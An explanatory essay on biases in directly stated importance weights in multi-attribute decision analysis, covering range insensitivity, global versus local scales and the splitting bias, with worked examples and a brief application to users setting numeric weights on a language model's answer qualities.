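# Biases in Directly Stated Importance Weights, and What They Imply for User-Set Weights on AI Behavior

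## What an importance weight measures

An importance weight is a number that represents how much one consideration counts relative to the others when someone compares options that differ in several respects. A tenant choosing between apartments cares about the rent and the journey to work, and the weights on these show how far a gain on one makes up for a loss on the other. Decision analysis, which develops formal methods for such choices, has used importance weights for half a century. *How to Use Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement for Social Decision-Making* (Edwards, 1976) works through applications to land use on the California coast, a federal research programme on child development and an index of water quality.

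People usually state the weights directly. Experiments have found systematic errors in these stated weights. They change too little with how much the options differ, they grow when an attribute is split into several parts, and they depend on how the question is asked. The same problems may arise when users of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, give numbers for how it should balance one quality of its answers against another. Judging whether a stated weight is wrong requires a formula that defines what the weight is supposed to measure.

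### The additive value model

Analysts call each respect in which options differ and have value an attribute. Their simplest and most common model values an option on each attribute separately, multiplies each value by that attribute's weight, and adds the products:

v(a) = w₁v₁(a₁) + w₂v₂(a₂) + … + wₙvₙ(aₙ) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(aᵢ)

Here a is an option, aᵢ is its level on attribute i (a rent of $1,100, say), vᵢ is the function that turns this level into a value, and wᵢ is the weight. Each vᵢ runs from 0 at the worst level under consideration to 1 at the best. By convention the weights sum to one, so an analyst with n attributes has only n − 1 weights to find. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman, 2021) explains that this convention is harmless because rescaling the whole function leaves the preferences it describes unchanged.

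The values in the formula represent strength of preference. *Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) gives the example of a thirsty person on a hot day who slightly prefers iced tea to iced coffee and strongly prefers either to no iced drink. The two drinks should therefore score close together and well above no drink. An onlooker can see which drink the person chooses but not how strongly they prefer it, so analysts have to ask.

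Even when every attribute has its own scale from 0 to 1, the scores cannot be meaningfully added, because full marks on rent and full marks on commuting may not be worth the same. Morton likens the scales to different currencies and the weights to exchange rates between them. A weight, formally called a "scaling constant", stretches or shrinks one attribute's scale until a unit on it is worth as much as a unit on any other.

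### A tenant's weights

Suppose a tenant is choosing among apartments that cost between $1,000 and $1,400 a month and are 10 to 40 minutes from work. The tenant would pay $10 more a month for each minute cut from the commute, which is a trade-off rate. Keeney (2002) describes such trade-offs in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* as defining how large a gain on one objective makes up for a shortfall on another. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every dollar counts the same as every other dollar, and every minute the same as every other minute.

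Moving from the highest rent to the lowest saves $400. Moving from the longest commute to the shortest saves 30 minutes, which at $10 each are worth $300 to this tenant. The weights are the shares of these two swings in their total:

w(rent) = 400 / 700 ≈ 0.57

w(commute) = 300 / 700 ≈ 0.43

Three apartments show the weights at work.

| Apartment | Rent | Commute | Value on rent | Value on commute | Overall value |
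|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,100 | 35 min | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| B | $1,300 | 15 min | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| C | $1,250 | 15 min | 0.375 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

A and B tie, as they should, because B costs $200 more and saves 20 minutes, which the tenant values at $200. C has the same commute as B and costs $50 less, so it ranks above both.

To get back from the weights to the trade-off rate, divide each weight by the range of its attribute. A dollar of rent is worth 0.57 / 400, or about 0.00143 units of overall value. A minute of commuting is worth 0.43 / 30, or about 0.0143. One minute therefore equals ten dollars. With R for the range, the rule for any two attributes with straight-line value functions is:

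worth of one unit of j, in units of i = (wⱼ / Rⱼ) ÷ (wᵢ / Rᵢ)

The weights alone are not enough for this calculation. A second tenant would pay $20 a minute and is looking at rents that span $800. This tenant's swings are worth $800 and $600, which give the same weights of 0.57 and 0.43. The two tenants have identical weights, but one values time twice as highly as the other.

In practice, value functions are often curved. In Morton's house-buying example, a fall in price from £220,000 to £180,000 is worth 50 points on a scale of 100, while a fall from £160,000 to £120,000 is worth only about 30. The weight still measures the whole swing from worst to best, but the trade-off rate changes along the scale, so the analyst has to read it from the slope of the curve at a given price instead of dividing the weight by the full range.

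### Importance without a range

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, use an apartment example to show how weights depend on the range. A renter values a $20 cut in rent as much as living 5 miles from work instead of 15. On the assumed scales of 0 to 100, the rent cut earns 10 points and the shorter distance earns 50, so rent must have five times the weight of distance for the two to count equally. If 15 and 5 miles had been the worst and best distances available, the shorter distance would have earned 100 points, and rent would have needed ten times the weight of distance, even though the renter's preferences were the same.

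Analysts have some choice over where a scale begins and ends. A local scale runs from the worst to the best of the options at hand, and a global scale runs between fixed end points that do not depend on those options. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, illustrates the difference with three plasma televisions priced at $5,050, $5,075 and $5,200. On a local scale, the cheapest scores one and the most expensive scores zero. On a global scale from $6,000 (worst) to $4,000 (best), they score 0.475 and 0.40. The $150 difference between them covers the whole local scale but only 7.5 per cent of the global one. So, if the other attributes keep their scales, an analyst who moves from the global scale to the local one should cut the weight on price to 7.5 per cent of its former size, before rescaling all the weights to sum to one.

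Ordinary talk about importance leaves out the amounts at stake. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt point to remarks such as "money is always the most important consideration", which suggest that importance stays the same from one situation to the next. Morton regards it as ill-formed to ask whether saving money or saving lives is more important. A well-formed question would be how much to pay for a particular safety feature that will save, on average, a particular number of lives.

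The 2024 version of the British government's guide *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* warns officials against deriving weights from relative importance alone, and gives the example of buying a family car. Most buyers would call safety highly important, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety does little to help them choose and should get a low weight. People can find this jarring, and Morton suggests that analysts speak of the weight of a swing, so that nobody takes a low number to mean that safety does not matter.

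The everyday sense has something going for it all the same. Monat reports a suggestion by Goldstein, who studied in 1990 how graduate students judged apartments: people may prefer to speak of importance in general because it tells others about the structure of their preferences without tying the statement to one set of options. Someone who says that safety matters more to them than comfort has probably said something true and useful. It just isn't yet a number that belongs in the additive formula. (How far people adjust their weights when the range changes is an experimental question.)

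### Ways of asking

In *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, John and Edwards (1978) divide the methods for obtaining weights into two families. In direct methods, people judge the attributes themselves, while in indirect methods they judge whole options and the weights are calculated from their answers. The tenant for whom a minute is worth $10 can illustrate how six common methods work, assuming perfectly consistent answers.

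In direct rating, the tenant scores each attribute on its own, for instance from 0 to 100, and the analyst divides each score by the total. Ratings of 80 for rent and 60 for the commute would produce the correct weights.

In point allocation, the tenant divides a fixed number of points, often 100, among the attributes. The consistent answer is 57 for rent and 43 for the commute. Unlike with separate ratings, giving more points to one attribute leaves fewer for the others.

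In ratio weighting, a person judges how many times as important one attribute is as another. In SMART, a simple rating technique associated with Edwards, the person ranks the attributes, gives 10 to the least important, and expresses the others as multiples of it. The tenant's commute gets 10 and rent gets a little over 13. Some analysts collect only the ranking and calculate the weights from it, which loses a good deal of information. One standard formula that John and Edwards describe would give the tenant's two attributes weights of 0.67 and 0.33, however much more important the first is than the second.

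These questions don't have to mention a range, although an analyst can add one to the instructions. Swing weighting always includes one. The tenant imagines an apartment with the worst level of both attributes, $1,400 and 40 minutes, and says which attribute to move to its best level first. The most valuable swing, here the rent, gets 100, and the tenant rates the other swing as a proportion of it, here 75.

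The trade-off method never asks for a weight. The tenant compares an apartment at $1,000 and 40 minutes with one at $1,400 and 10 minutes and prefers the first. The analyst then raises the rent of the first until the tenant finds the two equally good, which happens at $1,100. That rent has a value of 0.75 on the rent scale, and every other term in the comparison is either zero or a full swing, so the equality reduces to:

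0.75 × w(rent) = w(commute)

Since the weights sum to one, they must be 0.57 and 0.43. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) describes the general procedure, in which n attributes require n − 1 such pairs and the person typically adjusts the most important attribute.

Pricing out measures the value of the other attributes in money. The tenant says they would pay up to $300 more in rent for a commute of 10 minutes instead of 40. The analyst compares this with the $400 swing in rent, which gives commute and rent weights in the ratio 3 to 4. Any further attributes are priced the same way.

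A consistent tenant gets the same weights from all six methods, though real people often do not. Analysts also disagree about which kind of question to use. Edwards favoured simple ratings because, in his experience, judgments of indifference between hypothetical options were unreliable and unrepresentative of real preferences. Making these judgments also bored people, some of whom rejected the whole process or accepted whatever answer the sequence of questions suggested. Swing weighting has a related weakness. When Sahlin and colleagues analysed options for eradicating an invasive crayfish from a Swedish water system, they objected that swing weighting makes experts compare extreme and unnatural outcomes, with all attributes but one in their worst state. They instead had their expert compare modest departures from a more familiar reference state.

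Against this, Morton holds that questions about bare relative importance are meaningless even though people can answer them. Both complaints seem fair. People can confidently answer an easy question with a number that has no definite meaning, and a well-defined question can be so artificial that their answers are mostly noise. Only experiments can settle how bad each problem is in practice.

### What adding up assumes

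The additive formula credits an option for its level on one attribute regardless of its levels on the others. Sun and colleagues give two conditions under which this is valid. The first is mutual preferential independence, which means that preferences over any group of attributes don't depend on the levels of the remaining attributes. The second is difference independence, which means that how strongly a person prefers one level of an attribute to another doesn't depend on the levels of the other attributes.

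Cases that break these conditions are easy to find. In one of Morton's, a buyer wants a house near a park or a swimming pool, but having one makes the other matter much less. He recommends replacing the two attributes with a more basic one, access to exercise. When there are only two attributes, the theory needs a stricter requirement, the Reidemeister condition, under which three suitably linked cases of indifference must imply a fourth. Morton describes a house buyer who would violate it. This buyer values extra space at a low price, which leaves money to give parties, but at a high price there is no money for parties and the space just means more cleaning, so no fixed number of points for space would be right.

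Some problems need a formula that isn't additive. Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year, which multiplies the length of a life by its quality, because zero extra years of life are worth nothing however good the health. For many other problems, the additive form still works as an approximation. Sahlin and colleagues concede that it restricts the preferences a person can express, but it means that combining the attributes only requires finding the weights.

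A user who asks a language model to be "70% helpful, 30% brief" is supplying weights of this kind, however the numbers reach the system, but hasn't said what ranges they apply to. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 10 and the length of an answer from 1,000 words (worst) to 100 (best), one point of helpfulness is worth 210 words. If the longest answer under consideration has 300 words instead, a point is worth about 47 words. The user may have had neither figure in mind. The additive form is open to doubt here too, because brevity is worth very little in an answer that doesn't help.

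## Weights that ignore the range of outcomes

A user is unlikely to revise "70% helpful, 30% brief" without being asked each time the range of answer lengths changes. Experiments going back to the 1970s suggest that asking doesn't help much either. When researchers show people a new range and ask for new weights, most adjust too little, and many don't adjust at all.

### How far a weight should move

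Suppose the cheapest and most expensive apartments on the tenant's list are rented to other people, and the remaining rents run from $1,100 to $1,300. Commutes still take between 10 and 40 minutes, and the tenant would still pay $10 for each minute saved. Rents now differ by at most $200, while the 30-minute difference in commutes is still worth $300, so the weight on rent should fall from 0.57 to 0.40 and the weight on commute should rise from 0.43 to 0.60.

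Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt derive the general rule from what happens to the scale. A saving of $200 used to earn half the rent scale and now earns all of it. To stop the same saving from counting twice as much as before, the analyst has to halve the weight on rent. In general, let T be the value of some step on the old scale divided by the value of the same step on the new one. The analyst multiplies the weight by T and then rescales all the weights to sum to one:

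new w₁ = T w₁ / (T w₁ + 1 − w₁)

With T = 0.5 and an old weight of 0.57, this gives a new weight of 0.40. When the value function is a straight line, T is the new range divided by the old one, so the weight must change in proportion to the range before rescaling. When several ranges change at once, each weight gets its own T.

Rescaling makes the rule harder to see. The rent range has halved, but the final weight on rent falls by only 30 per cent. The weight on the commute rises from 0.43 to 0.60, although the commutes have not changed. A tenant who looked only at the final weights could reasonably object that they had never cared that much about commuting.

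If the tenant keeps the old weights, dividing each one by its range gives a value of $5 for each minute of commuting, half the real rate. This can lead the tenant to choose the wrong apartment. For example, one apartment might cost $1,200 with a 20-minute commute, and another $1,130 with a 30-minute commute. The first is the better choice because it costs $70 more but saves ten minutes, which are worth $100 to this tenant. Under the old weights, those ten minutes are worth only $50, so the second apartment ranks higher.

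### An index of adjustment

To measure how much of the required change people actually make, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, developed a range sensitivity index. Monat gives the formula in an appendix. It compares each weight with the total of all the other weights, w / (1 − w), because this ratio changes in proportion to T when a single range changes:

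index = [ s / (1 − s) − o / (1 − o) ] ÷ [ r / (1 − r) − o / (1 − o) ]

Here o is the old weight, s is the weight the person states after the change, and r is the weight the rule requires. An index of 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none. A negative index means the person moved the weight in the wrong direction, and an index above 1 means they moved it too far.

The tenant's old ratio for rent is 0.57 / 0.43, or 1.33, and the required ratio is 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. If the tenant lowers the weight on rent to 0.50, the ratio becomes 1, which is halfway between them, so the index is 0.5. The new weights imply that a minute is worth $6.67, which corrects only a third of the error in the trade-off rate.

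### Experiments on stated weights

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt ran two experiments with students at the University of Southern California. In the first, 24 students used SMART to weight six attributes of apartments and six attributes of sites for a liquefied natural gas plant. They repeated both tasks after the researchers changed the range of one attribute. For example, the number of break-ins at the worst apartment complex went from 20 a year to 15, or from 15 to 20. The researchers told the students to take ranges into account, and explained that a weight five times as large meant that losing 10 per cent of the worth on that attribute was five times as bad.

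Four students could not follow the instructions, which left 20 people and 40 revised weights. Nineteen of these weights moved in the right direction, 16 in the wrong direction and five stayed the same. Most of the 19 did not move far enough, and only one of the 40 was correct. The required changes were typically small, between 0.01 and 0.05, so ordinary variation from one rating to the next may have hidden some real adjustment. The students' errors also had little effect on which option came out best, which differed from the result under the correct weights in only three of the 40 cases.

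The second experiment was much simpler and called for a larger change in the weights. Another 69 students saw three cars that differed only in heaviness and gas mileage, which was 10, 20 or 30 miles per gallon. The experimenter supplied the scores and said that mileage was twice as important as heaviness, giving weights of 0.667 and 0.333. The students then imagined an invention that doubled every car's mileage. This doubled the range of mileage, so the ratio of the weights should also double, to four to one, or 0.80 and 0.20.

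The experimenter asked 34 of the students whether the weights should change. Twenty-four said no. Five gave exactly the right answer, and three moved in the right direction but not far enough. The experimenter told the other 35 students to change the weights and asked for the new ratio, and they did worse. Thirteen could not produce weights that summed to one. Of the 21 answers in this group that showed a direction, 14 moved in the wrong one.

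Some of those 14 students may have had a good reason for their answer. Over 1,000 miles, a car that gets 30 miles per gallon uses about 67 gallons less than one that gets 10. After the invention, the best car gets 60 and the worst gets 20, so the difference is only about 33 gallons. A student who thought about fuel bills would conclude that mileage now mattered half as much. Four to one is the right answer only under the experimenter's scoring, which treats every extra mile per gallon as equally valuable. This reasoning doesn't justify the answer of the 24 students who saw no need for change, because the weights should change on either view.

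Later experiments with larger changes of range found partial adjustment. Von Nitzsch and Weber compared direct ratio judgments with weights calculated by regression from people's judgments. The adjustment was too small with both methods, though less so with regression. Monat puts their indices between 0.17 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. A tenant with an index of 0.34 would lower the weight on rent only to about 0.53, which values a minute at $6 instead of $10.

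How people are asked for their weights makes a large difference. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared direct importance ratings, swing weights and trade-offs in two experiments. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, describes one of the tasks, in which jobs differed in salary and vacation. Salaries ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, and vacations ranged from either 10 to 20 days or 5 to 25 days. Suppose someone judges the 10-day range of vacation to be one-fifth as important as the salary range. Those 10 days are then worth $2,000, or $200 each. If they still answer one-fifth for the 20-day range, each day is worth only $100.

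People who gave direct ratings barely adjusted their weights to the range of outcomes. By Monat's account, their index was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs, so people using the latter two methods made most of the required adjustment, but not all of it. Lin (2013), in *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, found the same pattern in a later experiment with four methods. Swing weights and trade-offs were more sensitive to range than direct ratios or the analytic hierarchy process, which calculates weights from pairwise comparisons of attributes. Lin used a version of this process that starts from the options and works up to the attributes, hoping to reduce the bias, but it did not appear to do so.

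Swing questions do not always work as well as they did for Fischer. Monat reports that in a 1984 study of pollution control by Stewart and Ely, swing weights responded only weakly to the range. Goldstein (1990), in *Judgments of relative importance in decision making*, had graduate students judge apartments with wide and narrow ranges of rent. The students changed their weights with the range, but he did not calculate whether they changed them enough. Verlegh, Schifferstein and Wittink (2002), in *Range and Number-of-Levels Effects in Derived and Stated Measures of Attribute Importance*, also found that the range affected people's own ratings of importance. Stated weights can therefore respond to range, but studies commonly find that they respond too little, by an amount that varies greatly between studies and methods.

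### Stable weights that are not an error

Monat's list of evidence also includes six experiments that Beattie and Baron published in 1991. These experiments measured something other than whether people ignore ranges, so the finding that weights did not change with the range in five of them is weaker support for that view than it appears.

As Baron explains, participants rated whole options that differed on two attributes, such as the price of a purchase and the time spent travelling to buy it, rather than stating weights. The researchers then calculated trade-off rates from these ratings. A trade-off rate should stay the same when the range changes, so a tenant who pays $10 a minute whether rents span $400 or $200 is consistent. Because the tenant's rate stays the same, the normalized weight has to change with the range.

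The exception among the six experiments fits this reading. It used invented scales of leadership and interpersonal skills, which participants could not connect with anything they already knew. The range was their only clue to what a score meant, so using it made sense. In a 1976 experiment by Levin, Kim and Corry, students judged other students from two exam grades, and the weights again did not vary. That experiment probably belongs with these results.

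The results of Beattie and Baron may not hold generally, because other experiments have found range effects in ratings of whole options, and Baron himself became more pessimistic about such ratings. If the results did hold, people would have fairly stable trade-off rates and would go wrong mainly when expressing them as weights, which would encourage anyone who can observe choices instead of asking for numbers.

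### When $100 decides the choice of car

Monat uses three cars to show how too little adjustment can change a decision.

| Car | Price | Miles per gallon | Performance (0–10) | Style (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord | $16,100 | 26 | 8 | 7 |
| Saturn | $16,000 | 23 | 5 | 5 |
| Cavalier | $15,900 | 22 | 5 | 4 |

The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and each of the other attributes 0.1. On local scales from 0 to 10, the Cavalier scores 10 for price and the Accord scores 0, although the prices differ by only $200. The Accord scores 10 for every other attribute.

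To calculate the required adjustment, Monat assumes that the buyer's original weights refer to wider ranges, including a range of $8,000 for price. The actual prices cover one-fortieth of that range, so before rescaling, the weight on price shrinks to one-fortieth of its original size. The other weights each shrink to between one-fifth and three-tenths of their original size. The next table shows the weights and total scores for no adjustment, partial adjustment and full adjustment.

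| Adjustment | Price | Mileage | Performance | Style | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (index 0) | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 3.00 | 4.08 | 7.00 |
| Partial (index 0.62 for price) | 0.507 | 0.132 | 0.181 | 0.181 | 4.94 | 3.47 | 5.07 |
| Full (index 1) | 0.179 | 0.205 | 0.308 | 0.308 | 8.21 | 2.43 | 1.79 |

With no adjustment, the Cavalier wins easily because it is $100 cheaper than the Saturn and $200 cheaper than the Accord. (The article's text gives the Accord's score as 0.3, but the tables give 3.0.) The Cavalier still wins narrowly at an index of 0.62, but it comes last with full adjustment.

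If the weight of 0.7 on price refers to a range of $8,000 and the weight of 0.1 on style refers to the full ten points, the buyer would pay about $114 for one more point of style. By the same reasoning, the Accord's advantages over the Cavalier are worth about $914 to this buyer and cost $200. Applying the unadjusted weights to the local scales wrongly reduces the value of a point of style to less than $10.

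Monat concludes that in this case the index must be higher than 0.62 to ensure the right decision. That is correct, but only for these three cars and these weights. The Accord has full marks on every attribute except price and the Cavalier has full marks only on price, so which of them wins depends on whether price has more than half of the total weight. Price drops below half at an index of about 0.63, so his partial weights are almost exactly at the point where the winner changes. A less extreme original weight on price, or a larger difference in quality that the local scales did not hide, would have made the result less sensitive to small changes in the weights.

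### Why people adjust too little

According to Fischer's value-comparison hypothesis, the more a task makes people compare values across attributes, the more their weights respond to the range. Someone can rate the importance of vacation without thinking about salary, but swing questions and trade-offs require comparing the two. The hypothesis predicts how Fischer's methods ranked in sensitivity to the range, and Lin's results are consistent with it. The smaller bias that von Nitzsch and Weber found with regression also fits, if judging a whole option makes people consider all its attributes together.

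But the hypothesis does not explain why people still adjust too little when a question asks for a comparison. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt told students to compare equal proportional losses on different attributes, and the instructions had little visible effect. In Fischer's experiments, people failed to make 22 to 37 per cent of the required adjustment even when they judged trade-offs. Baron suggests this is partly because the researcher still fixes the range of one attribute in a trade-off question, and people can answer without paying enough attention to its size. In work he published with Greene in 1996, insensitivity to range fell further when people had to make up both amounts themselves, for example by naming a tax increase and a cut in land purchases for national parks that they would find equally significant.

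People may also keep their weights fixed because of how they interpret "importance". Goldstein distinguished between a local interpretation, which concerns the options at hand, and a global one, which concerns the attribute in general. Someone who uses the global interpretation has no reason to change a weight when an apartment drops off a list. The 24 students who told Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt that the weights should stay the same may have been correctly answering a question about global importance. Monat adds that people may resist changing their weights because doing so seems like admitting that their values depend on the situation.

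Goldstein's own study is evidence against this, since his participants did adjust, and he concluded that people do not hold on to a global interpretation. The meaning of the word also cannot explain insensitivity in questions that never use it. Baron describes a 1995 study by Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips, who asked people what they would pay for car safety devices. On average, people offered only 20 per cent more for a device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000. If they would pay $100 for the smaller reduction and $120 for the larger one, the price of each 1-in-100,000 reduction falls from $25 to $10. People make similar errors when they judge how bad blindness in one eye is compared with total blindness or with death. Baron suggests that all these errors could reflect a tendency to give the same answer whatever the question, though he leaves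 open whether they have a single cause.

It is also possible that people have a different range in mind from the one in front of them. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt noticed that people can rank attributes by importance without being given any options. They inferred that people may imagine a plausible set of options and would change their weights only if the world changed enough to make that set implausible. Monat makes the same case using the claim that saving lives is ten times as important as saving money. If asked about trillions of dollars and the life of a mass murderer, someone who says this would probably protest that they did not mean amounts or people like that. But the protest shows only that they had excluded some absurd cases, not that they had end points definite enough to support the number ten.

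Von Nitzsch and Weber tested a version of this idea. If people have an intuitive range in mind when they state weights, their weights for that range should be better than their weights for ranges chosen by a researcher, but the experiment found that they were not. Monat replies that the experiment never asked people for the best and worst levels they could conceive of, so its intuitive ranges were local ones. He also asked 42 people to score the food at two restaurants from 0 to 10, and 88 per cent said that they had compared the two with other restaurants they knew. This is decent evidence that people score options against a wider set of alternatives, but it is not direct evidence of how they arrive at weights.

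If people have a definite range in mind, an analyst can ask for it and convert their weights into trade-off rates, but if they are expressing importance in general, there may be no range to recover, and any conversion will be partly arbitrary. Existing experiments do not show which of these is more common, and both may happen, even in the same person.

### Changing the question or fixing the scale

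As early as 1978, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggested two ways to address this problem. The first was to drop the word "importance" and ask people to compare specific improvements. The second was to keep the importance judgments but define each scale over a plausible set of options instead of the available set. They thought how to choose the ends of such scales was a question for experiments.

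Weber and Borcherding (1993) reviewed the research in *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making* and, according to Monat, advised analysts against methods that rely on importance judgments. The experiments support this advice insofar as swing weights and trade-offs have a higher index than direct ratings. But those methods have their own problems. For example, Sun and colleagues found an anchoring bias in the trade-off method in a study of 336 participants.

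Monat calls the advice surprising and unfounded, and proposes that people keep their importance weights. The analyst should instead ask them what level of each attribute they would call terrible and what level they would call excellent, and use these as the ends of a global scale. If $20,000 is a terrible price and $12,000 an excellent one, the prices of the three cars above score 4.875, 5.000 and 5.125 out of 10. The weight of 0.7 can stay because the small differences in price now produce only small differences in score. The Accord wins with 6.07 points, ahead of the Saturn with 4.15 and the Cavalier with 3.90. These totals come from a table that uses slightly different weights and leaves performance and style on local scales, but the order is the same with the original weights and global scales for all four attributes.

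In the additive model, a global scale with fixed weights and a local scale with fully adjusted weights always rank the options in the same order, because both express the same trade-off rates. The proposal to use a global scale therefore depends on the psychological claim that people can name the ends of a global scale more accurately than they can adjust weights to a local one.

Monat tested it on 42 graduate students and staff at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, with the same three models of car at prices between $22,900 and $23,100. Each person named terrible and excellent levels for price and mileage, then gave importance weights with instructions to disregard the three cars. They also gave swing weights for local scales. With global scales, the Accord scored highest and the Cavalier lowest for every person. With swing weights, the Accord still scored highest for 41 people, but the Cavalier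 scored above the Saturn for six. In a similar experiment with plasma televisions, 23 per cent of participants got the equivalent reversal with swing weights and nobody did with global scales. There was little difference between the two methods for electric guitars. About two-thirds of the people who weighted the cars preferred giving importance weights, often because they found them less confusing.

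These results are weaker than they look. Monat counts ranking the Cavalier above the Saturn as an error because the Cavalier is only $100 cheaper and has slightly worse mileage and style. He bases this on his own expectation, which most buyers would probably share, rather than on participants' choices between the two cars. He also designed the experiments around cases where local scales might fail, with nearly equal prices and a potentially high weight on price. On the typical global scales in the car experiment, $100 earns 0.08 points out of 10, while the Saturn's advantage in style earns a full point. Price would need about 13 times the weight of style for the Cavalier to win, even if mileage counted for nothing, and a method that ignored price altogether would have gotten a perfect score on this test.

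Among people for whom the two methods ranked the cars alike, the median weight on price was 0.32 for importance and 0.11 for the swing. Among those whose rankings differed, the medians were 0.36 and 0.33, so they had hardly adjusted for a range of $200 instead of $10,000. If the other three attributes shared the remaining weight equally, full adjustment would have reduced the weight on price to 0.03 or 0.04. On that rough assumption, the index is about 0.8 for the people whose rankings agreed and just over 0.1 for the rest. People also divided sharply on Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's simple car problem, where five gave the exact answer and 24 refused to change anything. An average index of 0.34 may therefore describe few people.

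Global scales also shift the difficulty to choosing the end points. Monat lets people base these on experience, imagination or what they could hope to achieve. For a dozen eggs, he suggests that experience might give prices from 80 cents to $3.50, and imagination from 10 cents to $10. A shopper who used the same importance weight with both scales would value a dollar nearly four times as highly on the narrower one. In his car experiment, the prices that participants considered terrible ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. This variation is harmless if each person's weight refers to the range they named, but the instructions did not tie the weights to those ranges, and Monat acknowledges that the link still needs testing.

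An analyst can make the link explicit by fixing global end points first and then asking for swing weights between them, as several teams have done. Monat questions this combination because it seems to account for the range twice. The range enters only once when the swings and scores use the same end points, but it would enter twice if the swings ran between local end points and the scores between global ones. For the tenant, the analyst could set the end points at $1,000 and $1,400 for rent and at 10 and 40 minutes for the commute. The weights of 0.57 and 0.43 would then remain correct when the list shrank to rents between $1,100 and $1,300, because those rents would score between 0.25 and 0.75 instead of between 0 and 1.

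People can still misjudge a swing, so it helps to tell them the trade-off rate their weights imply. A tenant may not know whether 0.57 is the right weight for rent, but can probably tell whether a minute is worth $5 or $10. Baron reports that participants in studies of health judgments did not seriously object to resolving inconsistencies of this kind, and that different measures agreed better after they did.

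## How splitting an attribute raises its weight

Before asking for any weights, an analyst must decide how finely to divide the attributes. The tenant's commute could be a single attribute, or the train ride and the walk from the station could be separate ones. This choice shouldn't affect how much the commute counts overall, but in experiments people tend to give an attribute more total weight when they see it in parts. Decision analysts call this the splitting bias.

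### Parts that outweigh the whole

Suppose the train rides on the tenant's list take 5 to 25 minutes and the walks take 5 to 15, so that the whole commute still takes 10 to 40. At $10 a minute, the swing on the train is worth $200 and the swing on foot $100, compared with $400 for rent. The weights are therefore 0.29 for the train, 0.14 for the walk and 0.57 for rent. The two parts add up to 0.43, which is the weight the commute had as a single attribute. For an attribute j with k parts, the rule is:

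w(j) = w(j₁) + w(j₂) + … + w(jₖ)

The weights of an attribute's parts should add up to the weight of the whole attribute, because moving every part from its worst level to its best is the same improvement as moving the whole attribute from worst to best.

If the tenant instead gives 50 points to rent and 25 to each part of the commute, the weights of the parts add up to 0.50. The full swing in commuting is then worth $400 to the tenant instead of $300. Avoiding a minute on the train is still worth $10, but the value of avoiding a minute on foot has risen to $20.

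The rule holds only if the best and worst levels of the parts add up to the best and worst levels of the whole, and on local scales they may not. Suppose only two apartments are left, one with a 25-minute train ride and a 5-minute walk, the other with a 5-minute ride and a 15-minute walk. The total commutes are 30 and 20 minutes, a range worth $100. The ranges of the parts are still worth $200 and $100, so a consistent tenant should give the parts more combined weight than the whole. A fair test of the splitting bias therefore has to use scales that meet this condition.

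Analysts usually arrange attributes in a value tree, which divides broad objectives into more specific attributes. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) shows one for traffic plans in the Helsinki area, with three objectives (personal service, the environment and socio-economic influences) above ten attributes such as travelling time and pollution. In non-hierarchical weighting, a person compares all the lowest-level attributes at once, and the weight of an objective is the sum of the weights below it. In hierarchical weighting, the person weights the objectives against each other, then weights the attributes within each branch, and the analyst multiplies the weights along each branch to get the final attribute weights. If an objective has a weight of 0.30 and its two attributes split it 60 to 40, their final weights are 0.18 and 0.12.

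*The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) reports an experiment in which people weighted the attributes in trees with three objectives and between three and six attributes below them. The more detailed parts of a tree received significantly more weight than the less detailed parts. This happened with several weighting techniques, though the bias was somewhat smaller when the researchers calculated weights from judgments of whole options. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018), a literature review, found five studies of the splitting bias, all of which reported differences between split and unsplit weights.

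Marttunen and colleagues, discussing the 1988 experiment, note that insensitivity to range can produce this bias by itself. Each part of an attribute has a smaller range than the whole. A tenant who rates rent at 80 and commuting at 60, but ignores ranges, might well rate the train ride and the walk at 60 each. The commute would then have 120 of the 200 points, or 0.60 of the weight instead of 0.43.

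### Reasons people had overlooked

Weber and colleagues instead suggested that the bias arises because describing an attribute in detail makes it more noticeable and easier to bring to mind. If detail works by reminding people of things, some of the extra weight may be deserved, because people often forget what matters to them.

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, measured how many relevant objectives people leave out. In three studies, MBA students wrote down every objective they could think of that was relevant to a decision. They then ticked the relevant objectives on a master list of about 30 and matched these to the ones they had written. A ticked objective without a match was one the student recognized as relevant but had not thought of.

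| Decision | Participants | Relevant objectives (mean) | Recognized only on the list (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business school | 62 | 13.6 | 7.6 |
| Business school, executive students | 70 | 14.3 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 7.9 |

According to the abstract, participants omitted nearly half of the relevant objectives, but these averages come to slightly more than half. The students choosing internships were making that decision at the time and had a week to think about it, with a reminder partway through.

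The internship students rated the objectives they had forgotten almost as important as the ones they had thought of themselves, with averages of 6.8 and 7.4 on a scale from 1 to 9. In the second study, the executive students ranked their top ten objectives a week after making their lists, and 35 per cent had not listed the one they now ranked first.

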